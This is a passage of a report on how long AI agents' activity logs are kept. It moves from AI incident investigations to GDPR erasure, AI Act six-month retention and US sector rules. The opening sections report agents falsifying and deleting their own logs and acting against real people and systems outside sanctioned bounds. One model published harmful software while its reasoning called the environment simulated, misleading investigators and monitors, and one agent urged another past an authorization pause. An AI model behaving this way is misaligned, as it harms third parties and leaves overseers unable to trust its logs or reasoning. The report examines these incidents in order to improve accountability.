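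- Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because its working environment had reset. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries, in which the agent appeared to run one command and had run another. Those that METR found were small, obvious tests. It could not rule out subtler ones.

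The falsified entries matter for any system in which the agent supplies part of its own log, as in AAuth. Agents in the OpenAI case also altered or deleted log files they could access, but the transcripts METR read came from another source. A copy that the agent can't write to is much better evidence.

Someone then has to read all of the logs, and searching them well costs far more than keeping them. METR's investigators relied heavily on AI agents for this work, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR found that they often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Anthropic's first search missed transcripts that were already in storage, and the company eventually widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan of these picked out 9.2 million for Claude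 to review, and the review found no further incident as serious as the four.

Auditors and investigators also need records of uneventful missions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. An operator who had kept only the records of those ten runs could describe the behaviour but could not say how common it was.

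### Can the agent's own account replace the log?

Keeping only a short summary written by the agent would be convenient, and one of the Claude incidents is a good test of whether it would be enough. Claude Mythos 5 was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it reached the real internet through a configuration error and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet around it as simulated. In July Anthropic accepted this account and reported that Claude had believed the software registry was part of the exercise.

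After a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on "what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had shown the tool outputs from the run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the surrounding story. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, while the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time during the run.

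They also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it acknowledged this in up to about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the software, the figure was close to zero. When they described a question as a private note that the operators would not read, acknowledgements rose from 13% to 27%. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when asked why it was going ahead. An investigator who had only the agent's account would have received different answers depending on when and how they asked.

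The most informative experiment compared what the model wrote with what it did. The researchers returned to the moment before the model committed to the plan, added evidence that the target was real, and let it continue many times. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. At that point, at least, the model's stated belief does not seem to have driven its behaviour. An unambiguous statement that the system was live did stop it from publishing the software by its original route.

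None of this proves that the model was lying, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. Reruns also don't reproduce the original situation exactly. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Ezell and colleagues also consider reasoning traces useful but warn that they may not reflect how the model reached its output. The traces are worth keeping as evidence of what the model wrote, but investigators need separate records of what it did.

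Reasoning that misleads an investigator can also mislead an automated monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those that looked for sabotage and recklessness in the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

All of these experiments started from the saved transcript, and the reruns also required the model. METR could not run such experiments on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to researchers. This is a reasonable way to contain a dangerous model, but it meant outside investigators could only read what the model had written.

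### A complete trace may not show who authorised an act

OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that the task did not cover this. Another agent in the test then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The log contains the instruction and its sender. A hurried reader could mistake the instruction for an approval, although the sender had no authority to approve anything.

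Pustozerova and colleagues want records to identify who first started an action and whose identity the agent used for each tool call. An agent that acts with a user's own login can leave entries in a service's logs that look exactly like the user's. An agent with its own identity leaves clearer traces, but they don't show whether a person, a parent agent or a line in a web page prompted the request.

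AAuth's approved text and permission decisions fill much but not all of this gap, because an automated service may have made the decision. If the log records only that the server granted the hotel booking, an auditor can't tell whether the user checked the price or a rule approved the booking. The entry needs to identify who or what decided and, for an automated decision, which version of the rule applied.

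## What does data protection law ask of the same records?

The details that help an investigator, such as complete prompts, tool outputs and the name behind each decision, also make the log a detailed record of people's lives. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to have a reason for keeping each part of that record, and to delete that part once no reason remains. When a mission ends, the organisation no longer needs the data to carry out the task, but it may have other reasons to keep it.

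### The case for deletion

Agents pick up information that nobody asked them to collect. In an analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Keivan Navaie imagines a user who asks an agent to schedule a follow-up with a Dr Rossi. The agent reads recent emails for context and sends the doctor's last message to an outside summarising service. It finds a hospital discharge note that mentions diabetes and adds the label "endocrinology" to the mailbox. When the appointment clashes with a union organising meeting, it uses a scheduling tool to negotiate a new time with the attendees. The log now points to an illness and to trade union activity, both of which the GDPR treats as especially sensitive. It may also identify the other people at the meeting, who never used the agent.

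*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), describes how such details accumulate. If a company uses one language model for several kinds of work, the model's log can contain the prompts from all of them. Expense claims, sick notes and customer complaints that used to be kept in separate systems then end up in one log, which an outside supplier may hold.

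Every copy of that log creates risks. An intruder can steal it, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it. Managers can search it for employees who seem slow or unhappy. The company can also reuse it for other purposes, such as training a model. The AEPD separates harms that might happen, such as a breach, from those that are certain. A log that records far more about employees than security requires intrudes on their privacy from the first day, even if nobody leaks it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites research showing that records kept for accountability can raise fears of surveillance and meet resistance at work.

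Deletion also protects people in a way that other safeguards can't, because a record that no longer exists doesn't need protecting. Encryption fails if someone obtains the key, a manager can change access rules, and a promise not to train on customers' logs may lapse if the company is sold. The people at the union meeting have a particularly strong claim to deletion, since they carry some of the risk of a long-lived log and get little of the benefit.

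Sometimes, though, the people recorded in the log need it themselves. For example, a passenger whose seat an agent cancelled by mistake has to show that it happened. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents and found that 37 clearly described records of the agent's activity, but only one clearly described a way for people to challenge an action. They suggest that an affected outsider may need to know only what the agent did to them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected. Because this is much less than a full trace, it supports keeping a record of those details for longer and deleting the full trace early.

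### From purpose to time limit

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Personal data is any information relating to an identifiable person, so even a mission's hash counts if the holder can connect it to a traveller's account. The GDPR doesn't apply to someone who uses an agent for purely personal or household matters, but it does apply to the businesses that supply the agent and the person server.

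Purpose limitation comes first because the other rules depend on it. Under Article 5(1)(b), an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and must not then use it in ways incompatible with them. For the Japan trip, the purposes might be to book the travel, deal with complaints, check that the agent stayed within its approval and detect attacks. "Improving our services" would be too vague to determine how much data is needed. *Data protection and privacy risks*, by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that organisations may define an agent's purposes too broadly to cover everything it could do. The ICO applies the UK's version of the GDPR, which has kept these principles. Its warning comes from a January 2026 report, which Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* describes as early thinking and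 not formal guidance.

Data minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits personal data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. If the agent asks the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list, the other guests' names never enter the log, and nobody has to remove them later. The AEPD also advises that a model shared between several kinds of work should record only the origin and type of each request. The content would go into the log of the work it belongs to, under that log's own rules.

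The data must also be "adequate" for its purpose. A log with too little detail to show who approved a payment won't settle a complaint, and an organisation would struggle to justify storing personal data that doesn't serve its purpose.

Under the storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, and must then delete or anonymise it. The principle sets no fixed number of days. In the ICO's example, a bank may need to keep video from a cash machine for several weeks, because a customer may not notice a suspicious withdrawal until the statement arrives. A pub can delete its video much sooner, because it hears about a fight almost at once. The records of an agent that spends money are more like the bank's video, since a suspicious payment may also go unnoticed until a statement arrives.

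Retention limits still apply to old logs after an organisation moves them offline, because the ICO treats an offline archive as personal data that the organisation is still processing. The ICO takes the same view of most records in which codes have replaced names.

Regulators and practitioners sometimes suggest retention periods. In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber recommends giving an agent data only for the short time it needs it. If an organisation has to keep the data longer, Webber advises documenting the legal justification and a clear period, "often a short window such as 30 days". The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, recommended in 2021 that organisations generally keep logs of who viewed or changed personal data for six months to a year. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because an entry showing that an employee opened a file usually reveals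 much less than the file itself, while an agent's log can contain both.

### A lawful basis for the log

An organisation also needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. The contract with the traveller can cover the booking, but it is harder to rely on for a log that the company keeps for its own security. If a law requires the log, that legal obligation is the basis. Otherwise the most likely basis is legitimate interests. To use it, the company must identify a genuine interest, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override its own interest. The AEPD accepts this basis for processing that is aimed at cybersecurity and is necessary and proportionate. Consent is a poor basis for an audit log because a user could withdraw it just as an investigation began.

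Article 9 requires a further justification for processing health details, trade union membership, religion and several other categories of data, and a general interest in security does not qualify. The possible grounds include explicit consent and the need to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim. A companion's explicit consent to tell the airline about a medical need would not cover keeping that information in a log for a year afterwards. Health details are therefore among the first things to remove from the log.

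### When someone asks for erasure

Article 17(1) gives a person the right to have data erased on any of six grounds:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purposes it had.
- The person has withdrawn consent, and there is no other legal ground for keeping the data.
- The person has successfully objected to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
- The organisation processed the data unlawfully.
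- EU or national law requires the organisation to erase it.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

The company has one month to respond and can take up to two more if the request is complex. For an audit log, the grounds for erasure that matter most are usually that the company no longer needs the data or that the person objects. If the company relies on legitimate interests, a traveller can object for reasons related to their own situation. The company must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds that override the traveller's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

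Article 17(3) contains five exceptions. Those for free expression, public health, and archiving or research will seldom apply to a holiday booking. The exception for legal obligations covers records that EU or national law requires the company to keep, so a retention rule in American law does not qualify on its own. The exception for legal claims covers data needed to establish, exercise or defend them. Both apply only as far as keeping the data is necessary, so a company that must keep an invoice for the tax authorities cannot use that obligation to justify keeping the emails the agent read while making the booking.

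The right to erasure has no separate exception for security or auditing. A company that wants to keep a security log after an erasure request must show that it still needs the data for that purpose and, if the person has objected, that its reasons are strong enough to override the objection. This is harder than citing a listed exception, and the company must do so for each request.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection regulators. Its *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) describes how 32 data protection authorities examined organisations' handling of erasure, using answers from 764 organisations. More than a dozen authorities reported difficulties with the exceptions to the right to erasure. Some organisations treated an exception as automatic without looking at the individual request, and others rejected an extremely high share of requests.

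Article 18 provides for restriction of processing as an alternative to erasure. The organisation may store the data but can otherwise use it only with the person's consent, for legal claims, to protect someone else's rights or for an important public interest. The organisation might move the records to a separate store that agents and ordinary staff can't open. The EDPB suggests restriction while an organisation is deciding on a request, and mentions it as a safeguard for data that the organisation has lawfully refused to erase.

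A person whose data is in the log can also use restriction to stop a deletion. If the company no longer needs the records but the traveller needs them for a claim over the second hotel charge, the traveller can ask the company to keep them.

### "We might need it one day"

The ICO rejects this argument, saying that an organisation should not keep personal data indefinitely "just in case", or when there is only a small chance that it will use it. In its report on agents, the ICO applies the same reasoning to access, saying that an organisation shouldn't give an agent access to information in the first place merely because it might be useful in future.

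Incident investigators can fairly reply that nobody knows in advance which log will matter. Anthropic, for example, did not find its January incident until August. If the law let organisations keep only the records they knew they would need, no security log would be lawful.

An agent operator can meet the objection the way the bank does with its cash machine video. The bank doesn't know which withdrawal will turn out to be fraudulent either, but it knows what it is looking for and how long customers usually take to notice, so it can estimate how long the video will be useful. The operator can likewise define a purpose, such as investigating unauthorised purchases, find evidence of how late people report them, and base the retention period on that evidence. Anthropic's seven-month delay is some support for keeping a record of an agent's actions for that long, but much weaker support for keeping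 the full contents of every traveller's inbox.

### "The task is over, so everything must go"

This argument depends on the log having only one purpose. If the company also intended the log for handling complaints and detecting attacks, those purposes can outlast the trip. The ICO says an organisation may not need to delete everything when its relationship with someone ends, and may keep enough to confirm that the relationship existed and is over. A business may also keep some data about a former customer to deal with complaints.

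The company needs to set these purposes and tell people about them at the start. If it adds an audit purpose only after receiving an erasure request, that purpose will look like an excuse. Each purpose also justifies keeping only the data needed for it. The EDPB describes an organisation that could not work out separate retention periods for its different activities, so it applied the longest one to everything. An agent operator that did the same would keep passport scans for as long as invoices.

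The GDPR's introductory text also rules out keeping a log solely to answer people's future questions about their data. The IAPP analysis is right that a well-organised trace makes such questions easier to answer, because it shows which data the agent used, where it went and why. But the company still needs another reason to keep the trace.

### A traveller asks for erasure

Suppose a company in the EU runs both the agent and the person server. The user accepts the agent's final report on the Japan trip on 20 April, and on 27 April asks the company to erase everything it holds about the mission. The company told the user at the outset that it would keep approvals and booking details to handle complaints, and would keep activity records for security for 90 days, a period invented for this example and not a legal standard. Nobody has complained yet, and the travellers leave on 7 May.

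| Record | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passport numbers and scans | Delete | The agent needed them only to book, and the airline has its own copy |
| The companion's medical needs | Delete | Health data with no continuing purpose |
| Emails fetched from the inbox | Delete | Mostly other people's messages, unrelated to any likely complaint |
| Seat preference saved in memory | Delete | Its only use was for the user's future trips |
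| Web pages, prompts and reasoning traces | Delete most; keep selected parts until the 90 days end | Needed to investigate an attack, if the company can justify it |
| Approved text, updates and permission decisions | Keep, restricted | Show what the user authorised |
| Booking references, dates and prices | Keep, restricted | Needed for a claim about the booking; tax law may also require some of them |
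| Mission's hash, state and reason for ending | Keep for now | The server uses them to refuse further requests |
| The erasure request and the reply | Keep a short record | Shows what the company did, and lets it repeat the deletion if it restores a backup |

The web pages, prompts and reasoning traces are the hardest records to decide on. The company has no security exception to rely on, so it has to show that it still needs them. It has a reasonable argument for keeping the web pages the agent read and the commands it ran, because the effects of a malicious page may not appear for weeks. Prompts and reasoning traces are more personal, and the company should remove passport and health details from any it keeps. If the user objects and nothing suggests an attack, the company might do better to delete the prompts and traces than to defend keeping them.

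The approvals and booking details could stay much longer. The ICO accepts that organisations may keep information to defend possible future claims, as long as they leave out anything that could not be relevant and delete the rest once a claim can no longer arise. Depending on the country, that could take years. A company that has never had a complaint later than six months after a trip would struggle to justify keeping the records for the whole period. Removing even one name from the approved text also changes its hash, which redaction techniques must account for.

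The company needs the small record of the mission's state mainly until the approval expires on 7 May. After that, even a restored backup could not reactivate the mission, and the company could delete the record.

Backups need their own erasure procedure. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always advisable, but expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, to any system they restore. Half of the authorities that responded had concerns about how organisations handle erasure in backups.

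The company must also deal with copies elsewhere. If the model provider works on the company's instructions, the company can tell it to delete the prompts. The airline and the hotel are normally controllers and make their own decisions. The company has to inform them of the erasure unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and it should make clear that the trip is still going ahead. Its reply to the user should list what it has kept and why, and mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court.

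The same rules would apply if the companion made the request instead, but the company might find it harder to comply because the companion has no account and their name could appear in a prompt, an email or a tool's output. The ICO warns that complicated data flows can make it hard to find what a system holds about one person. The AEPD therefore wants agents' memory and logs designed from the start to support requests for access, correction, erasure and restriction.

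A second hotel charge on 28 April would also change the answer, because the booking site's reply and the record of the agent's retries would become relevant to a claim. The company should restrict processing of both records before it deletes anything else, though it could still delete the passport scan.

### California's exceptions

The California Consumer Privacy Act also gives people a right to deletion, but its longer list of exceptions suits agent operators better. A business may keep information that is reasonably necessary to complete the transaction, fix errors that impair a product, comply with a legal obligation, or help ensure security, provided the security use is proportionate. A Californian company could cite security or debugging directly when refusing to delete part of a log, whereas a European company would have to base its argument on the purposes for which it holds the data.

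The right is also narrower, because it covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request. If a user supplied a companion's details, the companion may have no right to have them deleted. The Act still bars Californian businesses from keeping personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed, so they can't keep logs containing it forever.

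### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an effort to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under one proposed change to the definition of personal data, information would not have counted as personal for an organisation with no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. An outside auditor who received coded mission logs without the key might then have been free of most GDPR duties.

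The member states did not accept that change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, which has no position yet. In early December, *Digital Omnibus*, a news item from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was split. Until the two institutions agree, operators have to plan their logs around the current GDPR.

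## Which rules set a minimum time for keeping logs?

Few of the rules that set a minimum time for keeping logs deal with AI. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, and the duty doesn't start until December 2027. Other minimums depend on the industry an agent is used in, such as stockbroking or healthcare. They predate the wide use of agents, and most cover only a small part of what an agent's log can hold. The GDPR limits how long a company may keep an agent's log but sets no minimum.

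### Six months under the AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its work. If an employer uses an agent to read job applications, score the candidates and draw up a shortlist, the employer is the deployer and the company that sells the agent is the provider. The agent is high-risk because the Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses.

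The provider has to build the logging in. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system". That phrase covers how long the system must be able to log, not how long anyone must keep the entries. The log has to capture events that help to identify risks and substantial changes, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

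Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, where a system recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. It doesn't mention prompts, outputs or reasoning. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, suggests a much longer list for high-risk systems in general, including the input data, the outputs, and the model's version and settings, but its guide isn't binding. AESIA's sample log for a system that helps to decide promotions contains each candidate's profile and scores, the assessors' comments and the reasons for the decision, so it would be a substantial file on every employee who applied.

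Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs that the system generates automatically once it is running. Deployers have a matching duty under paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Each must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and at least six months. Each is responsible only for the logs under its own control, so the employer keeps those in its own systems and the provider those on its servers.

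The company that supplies the underlying AI model may also have a copy of the prompts, but selling access to a general model doesn't make it the provider of the recruitment system. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that final responsibility lies with the company that builds the high-risk system, which may struggle to get the technical information it needs from the model's supplier. If the two have a zero data retention agreement, the provider can't rely on the supplier for old prompts either, so it has to log any it will need.

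The duty covers whatever the system logs automatically, so if an agent logs every prompt in full, the provider or its customers must store applicants' CVs for six months. If the agent logs a reference to each CV instead, the employer can set a separate retention period for the CVs. The log must still contain enough to trace how the system worked, which limits how much a provider can leave out.

The Act does not clearly cover AAuth's mission log. It applies to logs that the AI system itself generates, whereas the person server records its own approvals and refusals. An employer that runs its own person server could argue that it need not keep those entries. A regulator might reply that the server is part of the system. Either way, an employer that deleted the entries would lose its best evidence of what it had authorised.

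Neither article specifies when the six months start. The most natural reading is that each entry has its own six months, counted from when the system recorded it. For a recruitment mission that runs from 1 March to 30 June 2028, the employer could then delete the first entries on 1 September but would have to keep the last until 30 December. Counting from the mission's termination is simpler and keeps the log complete, but the employer would have to justify keeping the earliest applicants' data four months longer.

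Six months may also be too short for the system's purpose. AESIA advises keeping a log meant to guard against discrimination for as long as that purpose requires, because someone may need to analyse past decisions. If rejected applicants can still bring a claim after nine months, an employer that deletes the log after six will have trouble showing that six months was an appropriate period.

### When other law changes the period

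Both articles allow other EU or national law to set a different period, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". Some laws require logs to be kept for longer, but data protection law usually favours shorter retention. The short summary of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Act, presents the exception as a reason to keep logs for longer.

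The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, so an employer can usually follow both laws. Once the AI Act's duty to keep the log applies, that legal obligation gives the employer a lawful basis for storing it and an exception to the right to erasure for the records the duty covers. The GDPR still governs what goes into the log, who can open it and what happens to it after the required period. For example, an employer can't add applicants' home addresses to the log for convenience and then cite the AI Act to refuse an applicant's erasure request.

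The case is harder when personal data should never have been in the log. The recruitment agent might read an applicant's email about a hospital stay and copy it into an entry, although the employer has no valid ground for processing health details. The qualification supports removing those details and keeping the rest of the entry, instead of storing the whole email for six months. National law could also set a shorter limit for some records, such as those that monitor employees. No court has decided how far the qualification reaches, because the duties don't apply yet.

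Banks and other financial institutions subject to internal governance rules under EU financial services law must keep the logs as part of the documentation that law already requires, so the retention period also depends on that law.

### When the duty starts

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with a listed high-risk use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. Parliament and the Council cited the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

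Until then, an EU company that keeps an agent's logs for six months does so by choice, unless another law requires it. If someone asks the company to erase their data, it can't cite the AI Act as a legal obligation to keep the logs and has to rely on one of the other grounds.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The law firm Cooley explains that this exemption applies to a type and model, so a provider can keep selling copies of an unchanged system. An agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the six-month minimum for years. Few agents stay the same for that long, although whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change may be disputed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

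Under the 2026 regulation, most of the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which could include an agent that controls a warehouse robot. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must reflect the provider's log-keeping duty in Article 19. The new requirements are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Which agents fall outside the high-risk class

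The AI Act would normally set no minimum time for keeping the Japan agent's logs, because booking travel isn't one of the listed high-risk uses and the agent isn't a safety component of a regulated product. The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a system that only assists the user, saves time or adds convenience doesn't qualify merely because it works inside a regulated product.

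The classification depends on the provider's intended purpose, which is hard to pin down for agents with many possible uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a broadly marketed system as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its uses or excludes the high-risk ones. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertisements showed the agent ranking job applicants.

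On that reading, a general-purpose agent could be high-risk even when booking a holiday, and its provider would have to keep any logs of the booking under the provider's control for at least six months. The travellers wouldn't have to, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. The legal minimum would then cover many more holiday logs than the list of high-risk uses suggests. But the guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when final, and the European Commission describes its thinking on AI agents as preliminary.

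An agent can also become high-risk after its provider has sold it. For example, an employer that uses a calendar agent to rank job applicants may have changed the agent's intended purpose. The employer can then take on the provider's duties, including the duty to keep logs under Article 19, in addition to its duties as a deployer.

Some systems with a listed use are still exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3), for instance if they perform a narrow procedural task. An agent that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants can't. Splitting the work among several agents doesn't make them exempt, because the draft guidelines assess agents that work together as one system, according to the law firm Freshfields. Having a person approve the shortlist doesn't either, because under the draft, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose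 or its class, according to Arthur Cox, another law firm. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, which creates a record of the decision not to treat it as high-risk.

### Ten-year and five-year records

Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep certain documents for ten years, but this requirement does not cover logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* lists what the provider must keep available to the authorities: the technical documentation, the documents on its quality management, any approvals and decisions by outside assessors, and the declaration that the system complies with the Act. The ten years start when the system goes on the market or into service, regardless of when its missions take place. If the recruitment agent goes on sale on 1 February 2028, the provider must keep its documentation until February 2038,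 but the log of a mission that ends on 30 June 2028 might be deleted by the end of that year.

Test logs are an exception. AESIA notes that the technical documentation includes log files from testing, along with dated and signed reports. A provider may therefore have to keep the log of a trial run for ten years but the log of a real mission for only six months. Testing a recruitment agent on real CVs could leave personal data in files the provider has to keep for a decade, which is a good reason to use invented applicants instead.

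AESIA also recommends documenting what the logs contain and how long the company keeps them. If a log from 2028 were gone by 2037, an investigator could still use that documentation to learn what kinds of information the log had held, but not what the agent did.

Under the general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary code published in 2025 for companies that make AI models, incident records have their own minimum period. Companies that sign the code's safety and security chapter agree to keep the information they gather on serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. The chapter is for makers of the most capable models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. A model's autonomy and use of tools can help to put it in that group. The Act has separate reporting duties for incidents with high-risk systems.

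If a model maker copies a mission's transcript into an incident file, the five-year term applies only to that copy. The term therefore doesn't protect the transcript of an incident that is still unnoticed, as Anthropic's January incident once was.

### Rules that depend on the agent's sector

Minimum retention times work differently under three US government rules and one industry standard. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to most hospitals and health insurers and to contractors that handle patient data for them. PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard, which businesses that handle card data usually have to follow by contract. M-21-31 is a 2021 memorandum in which the White House's Office of Management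 and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies which security logs to keep.

| Rule | Record covered | Minimum period | Start of the clock | Do an agent's prompts or reasoning count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Logs a high-risk system generates automatically | Six months | Not stated; most naturally, when the system makes each entry | Yes, if the system logs them automatically |
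| AI Act, Article 18 | The provider's technical and compliance documents | Ten years | When the system goes on the market or into service | Only where they form part of test logs |
| Code of practice | A model maker's information on serious incidents | Five years | Date of the document or the incident, whichever is later | Yes, if the company gathers them for the incident |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Order records and business communications; ledgers and some other core records | Three years; six years for the core records | Usually when the firm makes or receives the record | Messages to customers count; internal prompts and reasoning are unsettled |
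| HIPAA Security Rule | Security policies, and written records of actions the rule requires organisations to document | Six years | Creation or the last day in effect, whichever is later | Not as such |
| PCI DSS | Audit logs of systems that handle card data | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available | When the system makes each entry | Not as such |
| OMB M-21-31 | Listed types of security log | 12 months in active storage, then 18 in cold storage | When the system makes each entry | The memorandum doesn't list them |

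Records kept under a long minimum can still leave out important evidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of an agent that trades shares. On the first day, a false headline about an analyst's upgrade leads the agent to store the belief that a company's outlook is good. The agent buys 2,000 shares on the third day and 1,000 on the fifth, and a loss on the ninth prompts a review. The firm must keep the order records for three years. Those records would show both purchases but not the headline or the stored belief, either of which might disappear within weeks.

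Ren and colleagues write that order records still show what an agent ordered, but no longer show why. With an older trading program, a reviewer could look up the reason in its written rules. To recover the reason for an agent's order, the firm now has to preserve the agent's inputs, memory, configuration and authorisation. None of the studies they surveyed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. New US guidance on managing model risk at banks, issued in April 2026, doesn't fill this gap because it excludes agentic AI.

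Rule 17a-4 may cover some of this material because it requires firms to keep communications about their business, including internal messages. An analyst agent's message telling a trading agent to buy closely resembles an internal memo. The firm could object that no person wrote or read it, and the text of the rule doesn't settle the question. A firm can avoid this dispute with the SEC by keeping the messages that lead to each order.

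HIPAA's six-year retention rule doesn't clearly cover raw audit logs. The Security Rule requires a hospital to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data and to review those records regularly, but it sets no period for keeping the records themselves. A signed note that the hospital reviewed its agent's access in May is documentation that the hospital must keep for six years, but the thousands of log entries it reviewed may not count as documentation. If the agent writes something in a patient's chart, that text becomes part of the medical record, and state law usually sets how long the hospital must keep that record.

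PCI DSS requires a company to keep its audit log for a year, and the log has to show who used which system, when, from where and with what result. But the standard also forbids businesses to store a card's three- or four-digit security code after the payment is authorised, even in encrypted form, with an exception for card issuers. If the Japan traveller types the code into a prompt, a booking company subject to the standard has to remove the code from the logged prompt or keep it out of the log in the first place.

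M-21-31 has the longest minimum of the four for ordinary security logs, at 30 months in total, but agencies have to keep full copies of network traffic for only 72 hours. OMB chose this short period for the bulkiest and most revealing material even though it wrote the memorandum to help agencies investigate intrusions. An agent's complete prompts and tool outputs are more like the network traffic than a list of logins.

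### Standards that leave the number blank

Some standards require organisations to keep logs but let them choose how long. A well-known example is control AU-11 in NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, Special Publication 800-53, which many private companies use. The control, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-11 Audit Record Retention*, requires an organisation to keep audit records for an "organization-defined time period consistent with records retention policy", to support later investigations of incidents and meet its other retention requirements.

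A federal agency can fill the blank with the periods in M-21-31. A private company has to choose its own period. NIST requires only that it set one and follow it, so the company can't truthfully tell a customer that NIST requires it to keep agent logs for seven years. The accompanying guidance advises keeping records until the organisation no longer needs them for administrative, legal, audit or other operational purposes, which could justify keeping almost anything if read without data protection law.

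Open Security Architecture lists related rules beside the control, including the AI Act's two log-keeping articles, HIPAA's six-year rule, PCI DSS and the GDPR's limit on storage. Compliance teams often use lists like this to find rules on the same subject, but they still have to read each one to check whether it applies. HIPAA's six-year rule, for example, may not apply to the log.

AU-11 also has an optional addition that requires organisations to be able to retrieve old records. This matters for agents because their software changes quickly. A log from 2028 is of little use in 2030 if nobody can read its format or tell what its tool names referred to.

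### One required record does not justify the rest

Suppose the company that booked the Japan trip handles card data, and its payment system logs that the agent used the traveller's card at 13:52 on 20 April. PCI DSS requires the company to keep that entry for a year. It gives the company no reason to keep the prompt that led to the purchase, the hotel pages the agent read or the traveller's passport scan for that long. The standard applies by contract, so it isn't a legal obligation that would let a European company refuse an erasure request. Such a company would have to justify keeping even the card entry by citing its security interests, though the entry is brief and the argument is fairly easy to make.

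The same reasoning applies when a law sets the minimum. If a recruitment agent's provider must keep automatic logs for six months, that duty doesn't justify keeping applicants' CVs that never entered the log. A broker-dealer's duty to keep order records for three years doesn't cover a trader's unrelated messages that the agent happened to read.

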